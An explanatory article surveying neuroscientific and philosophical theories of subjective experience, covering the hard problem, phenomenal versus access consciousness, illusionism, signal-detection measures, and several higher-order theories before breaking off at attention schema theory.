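# Neuroscientific theories of subjective experience and how they are tested

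## What a theory of subjectivity has to explain

Subjectivity is the way experience seems to be present to a subject, from a first-person point of view. A person who looks at a red apple can sort it from the green ones and reach for it. If asked, she will also say that she experiences its redness, that the experience is hers, and that she has it from where she is sitting. Neuroscientific theories of subjective experience try to explain, in terms of brain processes, why she has such an experience or why she seems to have one.

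Scientists called consciousness a biological problem as early as 1902, but current research dates from 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch urged their colleagues to look for its neural correlates, the brain activity that accompanies experience. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. A few of them bear directly on subjectivity. In higher-order theories, experience depends on the brain's representation of its own states. According to attention schema theory, people believe they have experience because the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. Predictive processing theories start from the brain's predictions about the causes of its sensory signals, including signals from the body. Rival accounts explain consciousness in terms of the broadcasting of information across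 the brain (workspace theories), feedback within sensory areas (recurrent processing), integrated causal structure (integrated information theory) or the brainstem.

### Four things called subjectivity

These theories do not all aim at the same target, partly because the word "subjectivity" covers at least four things.

There is something it is like to see the apple. The phrase comes from Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), and the property it describes is usually called phenomenal consciousness. A mental state has this property when there is something it is like, for the one who has the state, to be in it. Seeing the red has it, but the person's belief that apples grow on trees presumably does not while she is thinking about something else.

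A theory of subjectivity also has to explain why an experience seems to belong to the person having it. In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel compare perceiving an apple with remembering a banana. The objects and the mental acts differ, but both experiences are like something *for* the person. Zahavi and Kriegel call this for-me-ness and think every possible experience has it. Critics say that experience continues without it in some psychiatric conditions and psychedelic states, and *Experiences without For-Me-Ness?* re-examines those cases. The disagreement may be partly verbal. *Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* describes how the philosopher Marie Guillot separates awareness of one's experience, awareness of oneself, and awareness of the experience as one's own. She argues that none of these entails another without further assumptions. If she is right, a drug could remove a person's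 awareness of herself and leave her awareness of what she sees intact.

A third thing to explain is the point of view. The apple appears from one side, at a certain distance and within reach of a hand, all relative to a place that is normally inside the person's body. Having this perspective does not seem to require thinking about oneself. Cleeremans and colleagues group it with mood, bodily ownership and the sense of agency as experiences of being a self that need no reflection. Nagel used "point of view" to mean more than a position in space. He held that "every subjective phenomenon is essentially connected with a single point of view", and that an objective physical theory would have to abandon that point of view and so miss the phenomenon.

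Finally, the person judges and says that she has the experience. This is the only one of the four that an observer can record directly.

### Being conscious at all, and being conscious of an apple

*Concepts and definitions of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2025) also distinguishes three uses of "conscious". First, a person is conscious when she is awake and responsive, but not when she is under anaesthesia or in a coma. Second, she is conscious *of* an apple when she sees it or has a thought of it as present. Third, a mental state, such as her seeing the apple, can itself be conscious or not. It is not conscious if, for example, an experimenter flashes the apple too briefly for her to notice but it still influences what she does next. Rosenthal and Weisberg allow that a frog might be awake and see flies, and so be conscious in the first two senses, without any of its mental states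 being conscious. Many neuroscientists make a related distinction between the level of consciousness (awake, dreaming, comatose) and its contents (an apple, a pain).

The theories disagree about what makes seeing conscious. A first-order representation is a brain state that represents something in the world or the body, such as activity in visual cortex that represents a red, round object in a particular place. A higher-order representation is a brain state that represents another brain state. It may be as complex as the thought "I am seeing red" or as simple as a tag marking the visual signal as reliable. Recurrent processing theorists hold that the right sort of first-order representation is enough for experience, but higher-order theorists think a first-order representation is unconscious unless a higher-order one accompanies it.

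The theories also differ in how much they are meant to explain. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, which followed a public debate in 2022, proponents of five theories wrote down what their theories should explain. Proponents of higher-order theories listed the presence or absence of experience. Proponents of integrated information theory also listed why particular experiences feel as they do, such as why visual space feels extended and time seems to flow. A result that counts against one of these theories may therefore be irrelevant to the other. Most experiments study awareness of stimuli such as the apple, because stimuli are easier to manipulate than a person's sense of being someone.

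### The hard problem

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) divides the questions about consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy ones concern abilities, such as telling red apples from green, attending to one of them, and reporting it. Scientists explain an ability by specifying a mechanism that performs it. "Easy" means only that this method is clear, and Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. When light from an apple reaches a person's retina, her visual system discriminates its wavelengths and she says "red", but one can still ask why she also has a sensation of vivid red.

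Chalmers contrasts experience with what the rest of science explains. A gene is whatever stores and transmits hereditary information, so someone who accepts that DNA does this but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". Someone can accept a complete account of how a person discriminates and reports red and still ask, without a similar misunderstanding, why the person experiences red. Chalmers leaves open that experience has a function, but claims that describing the function will not by itself explain the experience.

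Rosenthal and Weisberg think the trouble comes from the choice of concept. If a theorist starts with a notion of consciousness that nobody can explain in other terms, no explanation will satisfy. Support for such a notion comes largely from thought experiments. The best known involves a "zombie", an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person that lacks experience. Rosenthal and Weisberg doubt that anyone can imagine a completed science of the brain, as these thought experiments require. They think people can easily conceive of zombies because of present ignorance, while Chalmers takes this ease to reveal a real gap between functions and experience.

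### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, complained that theorists confuse two concepts that share the word "consciousness". One is phenomenal consciousness, which he thought he could only point to with synonyms and examples. The other is access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* examines a definition on which a state is access conscious when its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for rational control of action and speech. Content can be poised without being used, as when an apple's colour is available to a person who is doing nothing with it.

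Block criticized an inference from blindsight. Patients with damage to primary visual cortex typically have regions of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, yet some of them guess reliably whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information in reasoning or unprompted action. Several theorists concluded that the function of experience must be to make information usable. Block replied that these patients lack both phenomenal and access consciousness of the line, so the case cannot show that the missing experience is what prevents them from using the information.

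Block believes that phenomenal consciousness sometimes occurs without access consciousness, for instance in brief visual memories that a person experiences but cannot access. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose treating the two as necessary conditions for a single kind of consciousness. On their proposal, a conscious experience needs content of a potentially phenomenal kind, and some system in the brain must also access that content. If either is missing, the processing is unconscious. Theories centred on sensory areas could then explain the first condition, and theories centred on cognition could explain the second. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that this replaces Block's distinction with a different one that theorists already had, between what makes a state conscious at all and what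 makes it the particular conscious state it is. Phillips also objects that the proposal rules out by definition the experience without access that Block says can happen.

Phillips has the stronger argument in that exchange, since no definition can show that experience never occurs without access. The claim is still hard to test, because participants can only report an experience they have access to. Block considered a way around this in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. Researchers would find the neural basis of experience in cases where people are completely confident, then look for the same kind of activity in cases where they cannot report. This works only if the activity found in the clear cases underlies the experience itself and not access to it.

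### The meta-problem, realism and illusionism

Reports of experience are a more tractable target. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) uses "meta-problem" for the problem of explaining why people judge and say that they have experience that is hard to explain physically. The claim "Nothing you tell me about my brain will explain this red" raises this problem, while an ordinary report such as "I see a red apple" does not. Other examples are the judgements that the redness is not physical, that someone who had never seen red could not know what it is like, and that one person might experience green where another experiences red. Chalmers calls the dispositions behind such judgements problem intuitions. Because making these judgements is human behaviour, explaining them is strictly one of the easy problems.

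Philosophers tend to be too confident about how common the intuitions are outside philosophy. Chalmers found little experimental work on the central ones. In one related study, Sytsma and Machery found that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain, and concluded that ordinary people have no single concept of phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers replies that "see" also has a purely functional meaning, which people will naturally apply to a robot.

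Realists and illusionists disagree about what would follow from a solution. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares the options to three responses to an apparent case of psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. One could accept it and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force at work, or deny it and look for the trick. Radical realists about experience, including dualists, take the first approach. Conservative realists, including most physicalists, take the second, and illusionists take the third. Illusionists hold that experience only seems to have special properties, so a theory needs to explain why it seems to have them.

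The illusionist accepts that the person sees the apple and has some introspective awareness of seeing it. Frankish argues that introspection gives her a partial and distorted picture, in which a complicated set of physical features appears as one simple felt redness. He distinguishes this from a weaker view, on which the felt redness is real and only its supposed privacy or indescribability is illusory. One objection is that a seeming is already an experience. Frankish accepts that an illusionist who explained the illusion by a further feeling would defeat himself, so the seeming has to consist of representations and dispositions to judge that a theorist can describe in functional terms. Daniel Dennett compares the illusion to a computer's desktop, whose icons correspond only loosely to anything inside the machine but let the user control it. He adds that the brain contains no inner screen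 or inner user, only subsystems with limited access to one another.

Chalmers remains a realist, though he writes that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist. He thinks the best argument for illusionism is a debunking one. If scientists could explain every judgement about experience without mentioning experience, people would make those judgements whether or not they were true, and the judgements would no longer seem justified. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify belief in experience without that intuitive support, and suspects that any answer will need extravagant metaphysics. Realists, however, treat experience as a fact to be explained, not a hypothesis to account for what people say. Chalmers's 1995 paper opens by saying that we know nothing more intimately than experience. If so, an explanation of the reports leaves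 experience itself unexplained. Chalmers still expects such an explanation to help, because the mechanisms that produce the reports are presumably tied closely to experience, and he uses the meta-problem to test theories of every kind.

Realists also disagree among themselves. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) rejects Chalmers's case against a common form of physicalism, which holds that experiences are physical states even though analyzing the concepts would not reveal this. Realists and their opponents can still share much of the science. For instance, attention schema theorists start from the claim that a feeling must leave some trace in the brain before anyone can report it, and a realist can accept this.

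### Seen and unseen, and how to measure the difference

Realists and illusionists both need to know what changes when a person stops saying "I see nothing" and starts saying "I see an apple". The psychologist Bernard Baars compared conscious with unconscious states to find what distinguishes them, and called this the contrastive method. In its cleanest form, an experimenter flashes the same faint picture of an apple many times, at a strength where the participant reports it on about half the trials, and compares brain activity on "seen" and "unseen" trials. Because the picture is always the same, it cannot account for any difference, but factors other than experience still can. On seen trials, the signal in the visual system is often stronger, and the participant is better at answering questions about the apple and afterwards remembers and reports it. Cleeremans and colleagues list these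 among the confounds that researchers have to rule out. Blindsight attracts so much attention because it seems to separate, at least partly, how well a person performs from what she experiences.

Verbal report is the most direct measure and an easy one to misread. A "no" may mean that the person experienced nothing, or that she experienced something too faint to deserve a "yes". Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions about noisy signals, helps to separate ability from caution. The experimenter mixes in trials with no apple and records two proportions: the hit rate H, how often the participant says "yes" when the apple is there, and the false-alarm rate F, how often she says "yes" when it is not. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

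d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The model behind the formulas is simple. Every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies at random with the same spread whether or not an apple appeared, and the participant says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with an apple and the average without one. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages, and it is positive when she is reluctant to say "yes". Three invented participants show why both numbers are necessary:

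| Participant | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Ben and Carla report the apple equally often when it is there, but Ben detects it almost exactly as well as Anna and is only more cautious about reporting it. Neither sensitivity nor criterion directly measures experience. A change in criterion might alter only what a person is willing to say, or it might reflect a change in how things look to her, and we cannot tell which from the formulas.

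Confidence ratings also let researchers measure metacognition, which is people's judgment of their own mental performance. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence tracks accuracy, as distinct from how confident someone is overall. Suppose two people each answer 75 percent of questions about the apple correctly. One is confident on 70 percent of her correct answers and 30 percent of her errors, the other on 60 percent of both. Each is confident on 60 percent of all trials, but only the first person's confidence helps predict whether she is right. Metacognitive sensitivity tends to rise with d′ because errors are easier to notice when the signal is clear. Researchers therefore often compute meta-d′, the d′ at which an ideal observer would show the same pattern of confidence, and divide it by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the person used all the evidence behind the answers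 when rating confidence.

When people answer accurately but their confidence doesn't track their accuracy, the pattern resembles blindsight, and some researchers treat it as a sign of perception without awareness. Inferring either awareness or its absence from confidence is risky. A person may vividly experience a red blur and have no idea whether it was an apple, and her confidence might track her accuracy through processes that she doesn't experience at all.

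## Higher-order theories and awareness of one's own mental states

A person with blindsight guesses the direction of a line but reports no awareness of seeing it. Higher-order theorists think this lack of awareness is what makes her perception unconscious. They start from what the philosopher David Rosenthal calls the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, treat the principle as common sense that any theory should respect. Nobody would call a pain conscious if the sufferer were wholly unaware of being in pain.

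The principle matters only if perception can also occur without such awareness. Before the late nineteenth century, most philosophers assumed that every mental state is conscious, so they had little need to explain what makes a state conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* collects apparent counterexamples. Drivers "come to" after miles on automatic pilot, having steered around obstacles they were not consciously aware of. A patient known as D.F., with damage to both temporal lobes, performs at chance when asked how a slot is oriented, but posts a letter through it almost normally. Such cases don't favour higher-order theories on their own. A first-order theorist can explain D.F.'s case without appealing to awareness of her own states, by saying that the information guiding her hand is unconscious because it never reaches her beliefs.

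### From awareness to a higher-order representation

Under the simple version of the principle, too many states would count as conscious. If a man learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous, he becomes aware of his jealousy, but the jealousy may remain unconscious. So Weisberg and Rosenthal require that the awareness seem direct to the person, meaning that he doesn't notice any inference or observation behind it. They also require that he be aware of *himself* as being in the state, since a seemingly direct awareness of someone else's jealousy would not make that jealousy conscious.

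Explaining consciousness in terms of awareness need not be circular, even though the two words sound synonymous, because a person can be aware of a thing through a representation that is itself unconscious, as with an apple flashed too briefly for her to notice. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, holds, as most higher-order theorists do, that someone is aware of perceiving an apple by mentally representing her perception of it. On this view, consciously seeing an apple takes two representations, one of the apple and one of the seeing.

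If the second representation also had to be conscious, the principle would require a third to make the person aware of the second, then a fourth, and so on without end. Higher-order theorists avoid this regress by holding that the higher-order state is normally unconscious. It makes the person aware of her seeing, but she is not aware of the higher-order state itself. That state becomes conscious only when she deliberately introspects, through a third-order state that can remain unconscious. Because nobody can confirm by introspection that the higher-order states exist, theorists have to justify positing them by what they explain.

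It also means that a confidence rating does not directly measure the higher-order state, because people rate their confidence consciously. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau and LeDoux say that most proponents do not equate consciousness with metacognition. They defend confidence tasks because the two seem to share brain mechanisms, but note that many higher-order theorists still regard a person's report of awareness as better evidence.

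A more basic worry is that the principle picks out the wrong kind of consciousness. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that Nagel wrote of what it is like *for* the organism, and that a state could not be like anything for someone who was unaware of it. On Daniel Stoljar's reading, a state is phenomenally conscious when being in it makes the person feel some way, and she need not be aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can also alter a person's mood, and that Stoljar must therefore add that she is aware of the feeling. Stoljar could reply that anxiety absent from her experience does not make her *feel* any way, however much it changes her behaviour.

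### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

In Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order state is a thought with roughly the content "I, myself, am seeing red". It arises spontaneously, and the person usually doesn't know she is having it. Rosenthal prefers thought to the older idea of an inner sense that scans the mind as the eyes scan a room. There is no organ for such a sense, and no evidence that it has sensory qualities beyond those of the vision it monitors. Critics object that people can see many more shades than they have concepts for. Higher-order thought theorists answer that comparative concepts such as "slightly darker than" can capture a vast range of shades.

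The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that copying all the detail of perception into thoughts would overload the mind. He proposed that a perception is conscious if it is merely available to a higher-order system. Weisberg and Rosenthal point out that the feeling in a person's left foot is nearly always available in this sense, though she may be unaware of it until someone mentions it. They also doubt that there is as much detail as there seems to be, since people can take in a grove of trees at the edge of vision as a group, without the colour and shape of each tree.

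The theory offers a direct explanation of the first-person point of view. The higher-order thought refers to its own thinker, so whatever she is conscious of appears as a state that she is in, which fits the sense that an experience belongs to someone. The theory explains less about the point of view in space, because the apple's position to her left and within reach is presumably part of the first-order representation. It also explains why people can report conscious states but not unconscious ones, because someone who says "I see a red square" is putting the higher-order thought into words.

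Rosenthal assigns consciousness almost no function, because in his view the first-order state already carries out most of perception. In a passage quoted in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, he suggests that consciousness may be a by-product of processes that exist for other reasons.

### HOROR, or the higher-order state as the experience

Richard Brown accepts most of this account but disagrees about which state has the phenomenal character. In Rosenthal's account, the seeing becomes conscious. On Brown's theory, higher-order representation of a representation (HOROR), the higher-order state is phenomenally conscious, even though the person is unaware of being in it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has used the theory to explain emotion. A threat can activate the amygdala and make a person's heart race without any fear, and on this view she feels afraid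 only when she represents herself as being afraid.

In *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* (Brown, 2014), the higher-order state represents "the subject herself" as being in states directed at the world, so the first-person point of view is part of the experience's content from the start. LeDoux has since developed a version with more layers, in which perceptions, memories and body states feed a mental model that includes a running story about oneself. It is deliberately better suited to remembering one's childhood than to glimpsing an apple, since Brown and colleagues complain that the science of consciousness has concentrated on vision and neglected emotion and memory.

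According to Weisberg and Rosenthal, HOROR has the odd consequence that there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They concede that the dispute may be about words. The answer seems to depend on what happens when the higher-order representation doesn't match the first-order state.

### Lau's perceptual reality monitoring

Activity in the visual system that represents a red apple may come from seeing an apple, from imagining one, or from neurons firing at random. A brain that could not tell these apart would act on imagined objects as if they were real. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes that a higher-order mechanism assesses the first-order signal and marks it as a reliable reflection of the world, as internally generated, or as noise. He models the mechanism on generative adversarial networks, artificial networks in which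 one part produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In his theory, if the mechanism marks the signal as a genuine perception, the person consciously sees an apple and the rest of her mind can use the signal as grounds for belief.

The first-order representation supplies the apple's redness and roundness, and the mark only points to that representation. Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes Lau as saying that the character of an experience consists in how similar it is, subjectively, to all other possible experiences. On this view, the apple's red looks the way it does because of how similar it is to each of the other colours the person could see. It is closer to orange, for example, than to blue.

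Lau's theory, unlike Rosenthal's, gives consciousness a clear function, but how the brain would perform it is uncertain. In *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, Peters questions a version of Lau's theory in which the reality monitor works slowly and tags only one first-order representation as real.

Lau's theory has only a minimal first-person element. The mark doesn't refer to the perceiver, and its content is closer to "this is how the world is now" than to "I am seeing this". Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that a marker is enough to make anyone aware of being in a state. The theory explains well why the apple seems *present*, but to explain why it seems present *to her*, Lau would have to add something, perhaps that the marked signal guides her beliefs and no one else's.

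### Fleming's higher-order state space

Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, turned a related idea into equations. His aim is to explain how people arrive at reports such as "I see an apple" and "I see nothing". The model has three levels. At the bottom is the sensory signal, *x*. In the middle are its possible causes, *w*: an apple, an orange and so on, together with a single state for "nothing there". At the top is one variable, *A*, with two values, "present" and "absent". To judge whether it has seen something, the system adds up the support for each value across every cause compatible with it:

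P(A | x) ∝ P(A) Σ_w P(w | A) P(x | w)

Suppose the only possible stimulus is an apple, which appears on half the trials. The signal averages 2 when the apple is there and 0 when it is not, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If the signal on one trial is 1.5, then, leaving out a constant that cancels, the support for "present" is exp(−(1.5 − 2)²/2) = 0.88 and for "absent" is exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.32. The probability that something is present is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.32), or about 0.73. A signal of exactly 1 would make presence and absence equally likely.

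So far this is ordinary signal detection. The extra level matters once there is more than one thing to see. An orange could drive a second signal in the same way, with the two fruits equally likely. If both signals are 1.5, the probability that something is present is still 0.73, but it is equally likely to be either fruit. If the apple signal is 1 and the orange signal is −1, the probability that something is present falls to about 0.34, so the system reports seeing nothing. Yet in a forced choice between the fruits, it would choose the apple with 98 percent confidence. Fleming found the same pattern in simulations with tilted stripes, and it resembles blindsight.

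Beliefs about the senses also affect judgments about whether something was seen. Fleming imagines someone in a dark room whose visual cortex is in the same state whether her eyes are open or closed. With her eyes closed, she can be sure she did not see a faint flash, because she knows no usable signal could have come in. In the one-apple example, a system that assumed the noise had a standard deviation of 2 would put the probability of "present" at only 0.56 for the same signal of 1.5.

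The model is asymmetric because a stimulus can be present in countless ways but absent in only one. Deciding that a stimulus is present therefore tends to change more beliefs at the middle level than deciding that it is absent, while at the top level the two decisions produce about equal changes. From this, Fleming predicts that some part of the brain should respond as strongly to a decision that nothing was there as to a decision that something was.

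The top variable addresses the first-person point of view by separating what the thing is from what Fleming calls "whether I have seen it". But the equations contain no "I" and describe only a system that tracks whether its perception has any content. This would only partly satisfy someone who thinks experience must involve a subject. Fleming allows that inferring whether perception has content may be necessary for awareness without being sufficient.

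### Cleeremans and learning to be conscious

Fleming leaves open how a brain would acquire such a variable. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues make that process central in *Learning to Be Conscious* (2020), where they argue that the brain becomes conscious by continually and unconsciously learning to redescribe its own activity to itself.

Their simplest illustration uses three neurons. Neuron A drives neuron B, but this fact exists only in the connection between them, where no other part of the brain can use it. If a third neuron, C, becomes active when A is driving B, C's activity is a signal that other parts of the brain can use. On a larger scale, one network learns to turn perception into action, and a second network takes the first one's internal states as its input. The second network learns what state the first is in, how reliable and valuable that state is, and whether it is a belief,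 a hope or a regret.

A first-order representation has to be strong, stable and distinct enough before the brain can redescribe it. Very strong representations can leave awareness again, because a fully automatic skill needs no supervision. For example, skilled readers counting the letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of".

This theory gives the fullest account of the subject who has the experience. Cleeremans and colleagues hold that there is no experience without an experiencer, and that the experiencer is also learned. In their account, the brain predicts its own activity, the effects of its actions on the world, and the behaviour of other people. To predict other people, it must model their hidden mental states, and this gives it a model of what an agent is, which it then applies to itself. Unlike Rosenthal's higher-order states, the resulting redescriptions need not be thoughts,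 and they could occur anywhere in the brain.

"Redescription" needs careful definition, though. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, note that every layer of an artificial neural network transforms the output of the layer before it. If that made each layer a representation of a representation, almost any computer vision system would have higher-order states. Building on Cleeremans, they propose that a true higher-order representation represents the *process* that turns input into a first-order representation. To show this is possible, they trained many small networks on images or sounds and gave only the connection weights to another network, which learned to distinguish the visual networks from the auditory ones. This makes the definition precise enough to test, but it is not evidence that brains form such representations.

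### Rich or sparse, and right or wrong

Higher-order theories are better classified by how much the higher-order state contains and whether it can misrepresent its target than by their names. Fleming explains the first difference with an apple in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), which describes a project that tests higher-order theories against one another. On a sparse theory, the apple's redness and roundness are represented only in the visual system, and the higher-order state just indicates that this representation is strong and reliable. On a rich theory, the higher-order state also represents the redness and roundness.

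The second question is whether someone could consciously see green while her visual system represents red. Rich theories allow this because the higher-order state also represents colour and can misrepresent it. A sparse marker can be wrong about whether a signal is real, but it has no colour content, so it cannot make a red apple look green.

| Theory | Higher-order content | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
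| Rosenthal's higher-order thought | Rich: a description of one's own state | Any, including a state that does not exist |
| HOROR | Rich, as far as experience itself is rich | Any; experience follows the higher-order state |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | Sparse: a marker or pointer | Real, imagined or noise |
| Higher-order state space | Sparse: present or absent | Whether anything is there |
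| Learned redescription | Between the two, depending on what the brain has learned | Probably some, since learning can go wrong |

The last row is the least certain, because the account of learned redescription does not specify how much detail is carried over. Fleming also treats the amount of detail at each level as an empirical question and allows for intermediate positions. In sparse theories generally, the two levels together determine the experience, which higher-order theorists call joint determination. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, uses the term differently, reserving it for theories that put both contents in the same mental state.

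### Experience with nothing underneath

The longest-running objection to higher-order theories is that a higher-order thought might not match the mental state it is about. Suppose a person has the unconscious thought "I am seeing red" while her visual system represents green. If she experiences green, the thought seems to play no part in determining her experience, and if she experiences red, the same seems true of the visual state. Rosenthal accepts that she would experience red, and that she would do so even if she were in no visual state at all.

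Ned Block argued in 2011 that this last case, an empty higher-order thought, makes the theory contradict itself. Lau and Brown restate the argument in *The Emperor’s New Phenomenology?*. By the transitivity principle, a conscious state is one that the person is aware of being in. Here she is aware of being in a state of seeing red, but that state does not exist, so it cannot be conscious. Yet her experience is just like that of someone who really sees red. The only state that could be conscious is the higher-order thought, and she is not aware of having it, so the principle is false.

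One of Weisberg and Rosenthal's replies is that the thought is never wholly empty, because it always refers to the person who has it, and she is always in some state that it may be misdescribing. Their main reply is that she can be aware of a visual state that does not exist, just as Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger that does not exist. On their view, all that matters for consciousness is how her mental life appears to her. This removes the contradiction, but it requires giving up the theory's most natural formulation, on which a perception *becomes* conscious when a thought is directed at it, because consciousness cannot be a change in the perception if the perception need not exist.

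Block regards this as an abuse of the phrase "what it is like". Weisberg (2011) accepts the charge but argues that his sense of the phrase is the one that matters to a theory of consciousness. They disagree about whether what an experience is like consists in how things appear to its subject or belongs to the conscious state itself. Block can accept a modest higher-order theory, which explains one sense in which states are conscious, but he rejects an ambitious one, which aims to explain phenomenal consciousness. According to *Phenomenally HOT*, a blog post on his seminar, he holds that sensations can be phenomenally conscious without being conscious in the sense that the modest theory explains. Farrell's *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* also concludes that ambitious theories fail.

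HOROR avoids Block's argument by accepting its last step, and so identifies the conscious state with the higher-order state. Uriah Kriegel and Rocco Gennaro instead join the two levels. In their theories, a conscious state is a single complex with one part directed at the world and another directed at the first part, and there is no conscious state if either is missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal ask what holds the parts together. If the brain can produce the inner awareness without the first part, it is unclear why that awareness should make no difference to how things seem.

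Lau and Brown reply that the objection also creates a problem for first-order theorists. They argue that something close to empty higher-order states does occur, for instance in people who have vivid hallucinations after damage to primary visual cortex, and that first-order theorists must then explain an experience that lacks the right first-order state. The argument works well against the view, favoured by Block, that experience requires feedback to primary visual cortex. It is weaker against first-order theories in general, since other visual areas may still represent what the patient reports.

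Weisberg and Rosenthal's example is change blindness, in which people miss a large change in a picture. They remain aware of the object as it was, although their visual system registers it as it is now. A lingering first-order trace of the old picture might also explain this. To decide between the explanations, experimenters would need a case in which the first-order content measurably differs from the experience.

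### Infants and animals

If consciously seeing red requires the thought "I am seeing red", newborns and dogs seem unable to do it. Higher-order theorists have mostly replied by weakening this requirement. Brown and colleagues say that some versions appeal to innate concepts and others to no concepts at all, and that the "I" need not be a self that anyone consciously thinks about. Using a distinction from the psychologist Endel Tulving, they also suggest that only humans may be aware of themselves as the owners of their experiences, while some other animals, especially primates, may be aware of what they perceive and remember.

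They add that still other animals may have more primitive awareness, such as awareness of body states, without higher-order representation. If that awareness feels like something, then experience does not require higher-order representation. If it does not, the original objection still applies.

The objection is sharper when applied to emotion. A commentator on *The Affective Core of the Self* protests that LeDoux and Brown's account gives animals a "defensive survival circuit" but no fear, despite Jaak Panksepp's decades of work on emotional circuits that all mammals share. LeDoux and Brown can answer that shared circuits are evidence of shared responses to threat, which they accept, but don't settle whether animals feel anything. Neither side can test its view by verbal report, because animals can't describe their feelings.

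Sparse theories may not escape the problem, because even a simple variable, such as a marker that needs no concepts, can be hard to learn. Fleming suspects that a general notion of presence, separate from any particular colour or shape, may take a long time to develop and be rare among cognitive systems. Cleeremans and colleagues argue that consciousness requires powerful processing, constant learning and a rich social environment in which a system can learn about itself. They list the development of children raised in isolation as an open question. Newborns, who have hardly begun to model other people, present the same difficulty, which many readers will take as a reason to doubt the social requirement.

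### Why representing a state should make it felt

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked why being aware of a mental state should make it conscious, when being aware of a rock does not make the rock conscious. Rosenthal replies that a higher-order thought represents the person herself as being in a state, and while she can be in a visual state, there is no such thing as being in a rock state. The liver is a harder case, because she can truly think "I am metabolizing bilirubin" without that state of her liver becoming conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that liver states do not trigger such thoughts spontaneously, without apparent inference. That is true of people as they are, but it is less clear what would follow if a surgeon connected someone's liver to her prefrontal cortex so that its states did trigger them this way. On the theory, she would presumably seem to herself to be in a liver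 state, and whatever that was like would depend on how the thought described it.

These puzzles stem from the suspicion that a representation of a representation is only more information processing. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's book, raises the question of why re-representing perceptions and memories should be more than another cognitive process.

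Weisberg and Rosenthal try to answer by dividing the problem in two. They argue that sensory qualities such as red can occur unconsciously, and that a theorist can explain them by their role in telling colours apart. Higher-order representation then explains how a person becomes aware of being in a state with such a quality. A critic will object that neither unconscious red nor an unconscious thought about it is felt, so the theorist must still explain why the two together are felt. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that there being something it is like for a person to be in a state just is her being aware of the state in this way, so nothing remains to be explained.

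They also explain why this answer seems so unsatisfying. Because the higher-order state is unconscious, the person cannot notice it, and her experience seems to be conscious in itself. If the higher-order state also compresses or omits the detail of the sensory state, red will seem simple and impossible to describe even though the underlying state is complicated and describable. The theory therefore predicts that people will feel it leaves something out, which makes it a candidate solution to the meta-problem.

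Realists and illusionists can both use this explanation. An illusionist will say that the higher-order state produces the distorted picture Frankish describes, and that nothing further needs explaining. Weisberg and Rosenthal are realists who hold that conscious experience exists and consists in mental appearance, although people are mistaken about its nature. A realist who thinks that experience is more than appearance can accept this account of why it seems mysterious, but will still deny that an unconscious thought about a colour could be what seeing the colour is like.

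## Attention schema theory and the brain's model of attention

Attention schema theory, like higher-order theories, explains awareness by the brain's representation of its own activity, but it gives that representation a practical function. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who proposed the theory with Sabine Kastner in 2011, holds that the brain uses a simplified model of attention to help control its attention. He thinks people believe they have subjective experience because of what this model contains and what it leaves out.

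### Controlling attention

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition between signals. The senses supply far more information than the brain can process in depth, so representations of different things suppress one another, starting in the circuitry of the eye and continuing at every later stage. When a person attends to an apple, the signals that represent it are stronger than competing signals and have more influence on what she decides, does and remembers. A flash can draw her attention through its intensity alone, while her goals can strengthen the signals relevant to her task. She can attend to a voice, a memory or something at the edge of her vision while looking straight at the apple.

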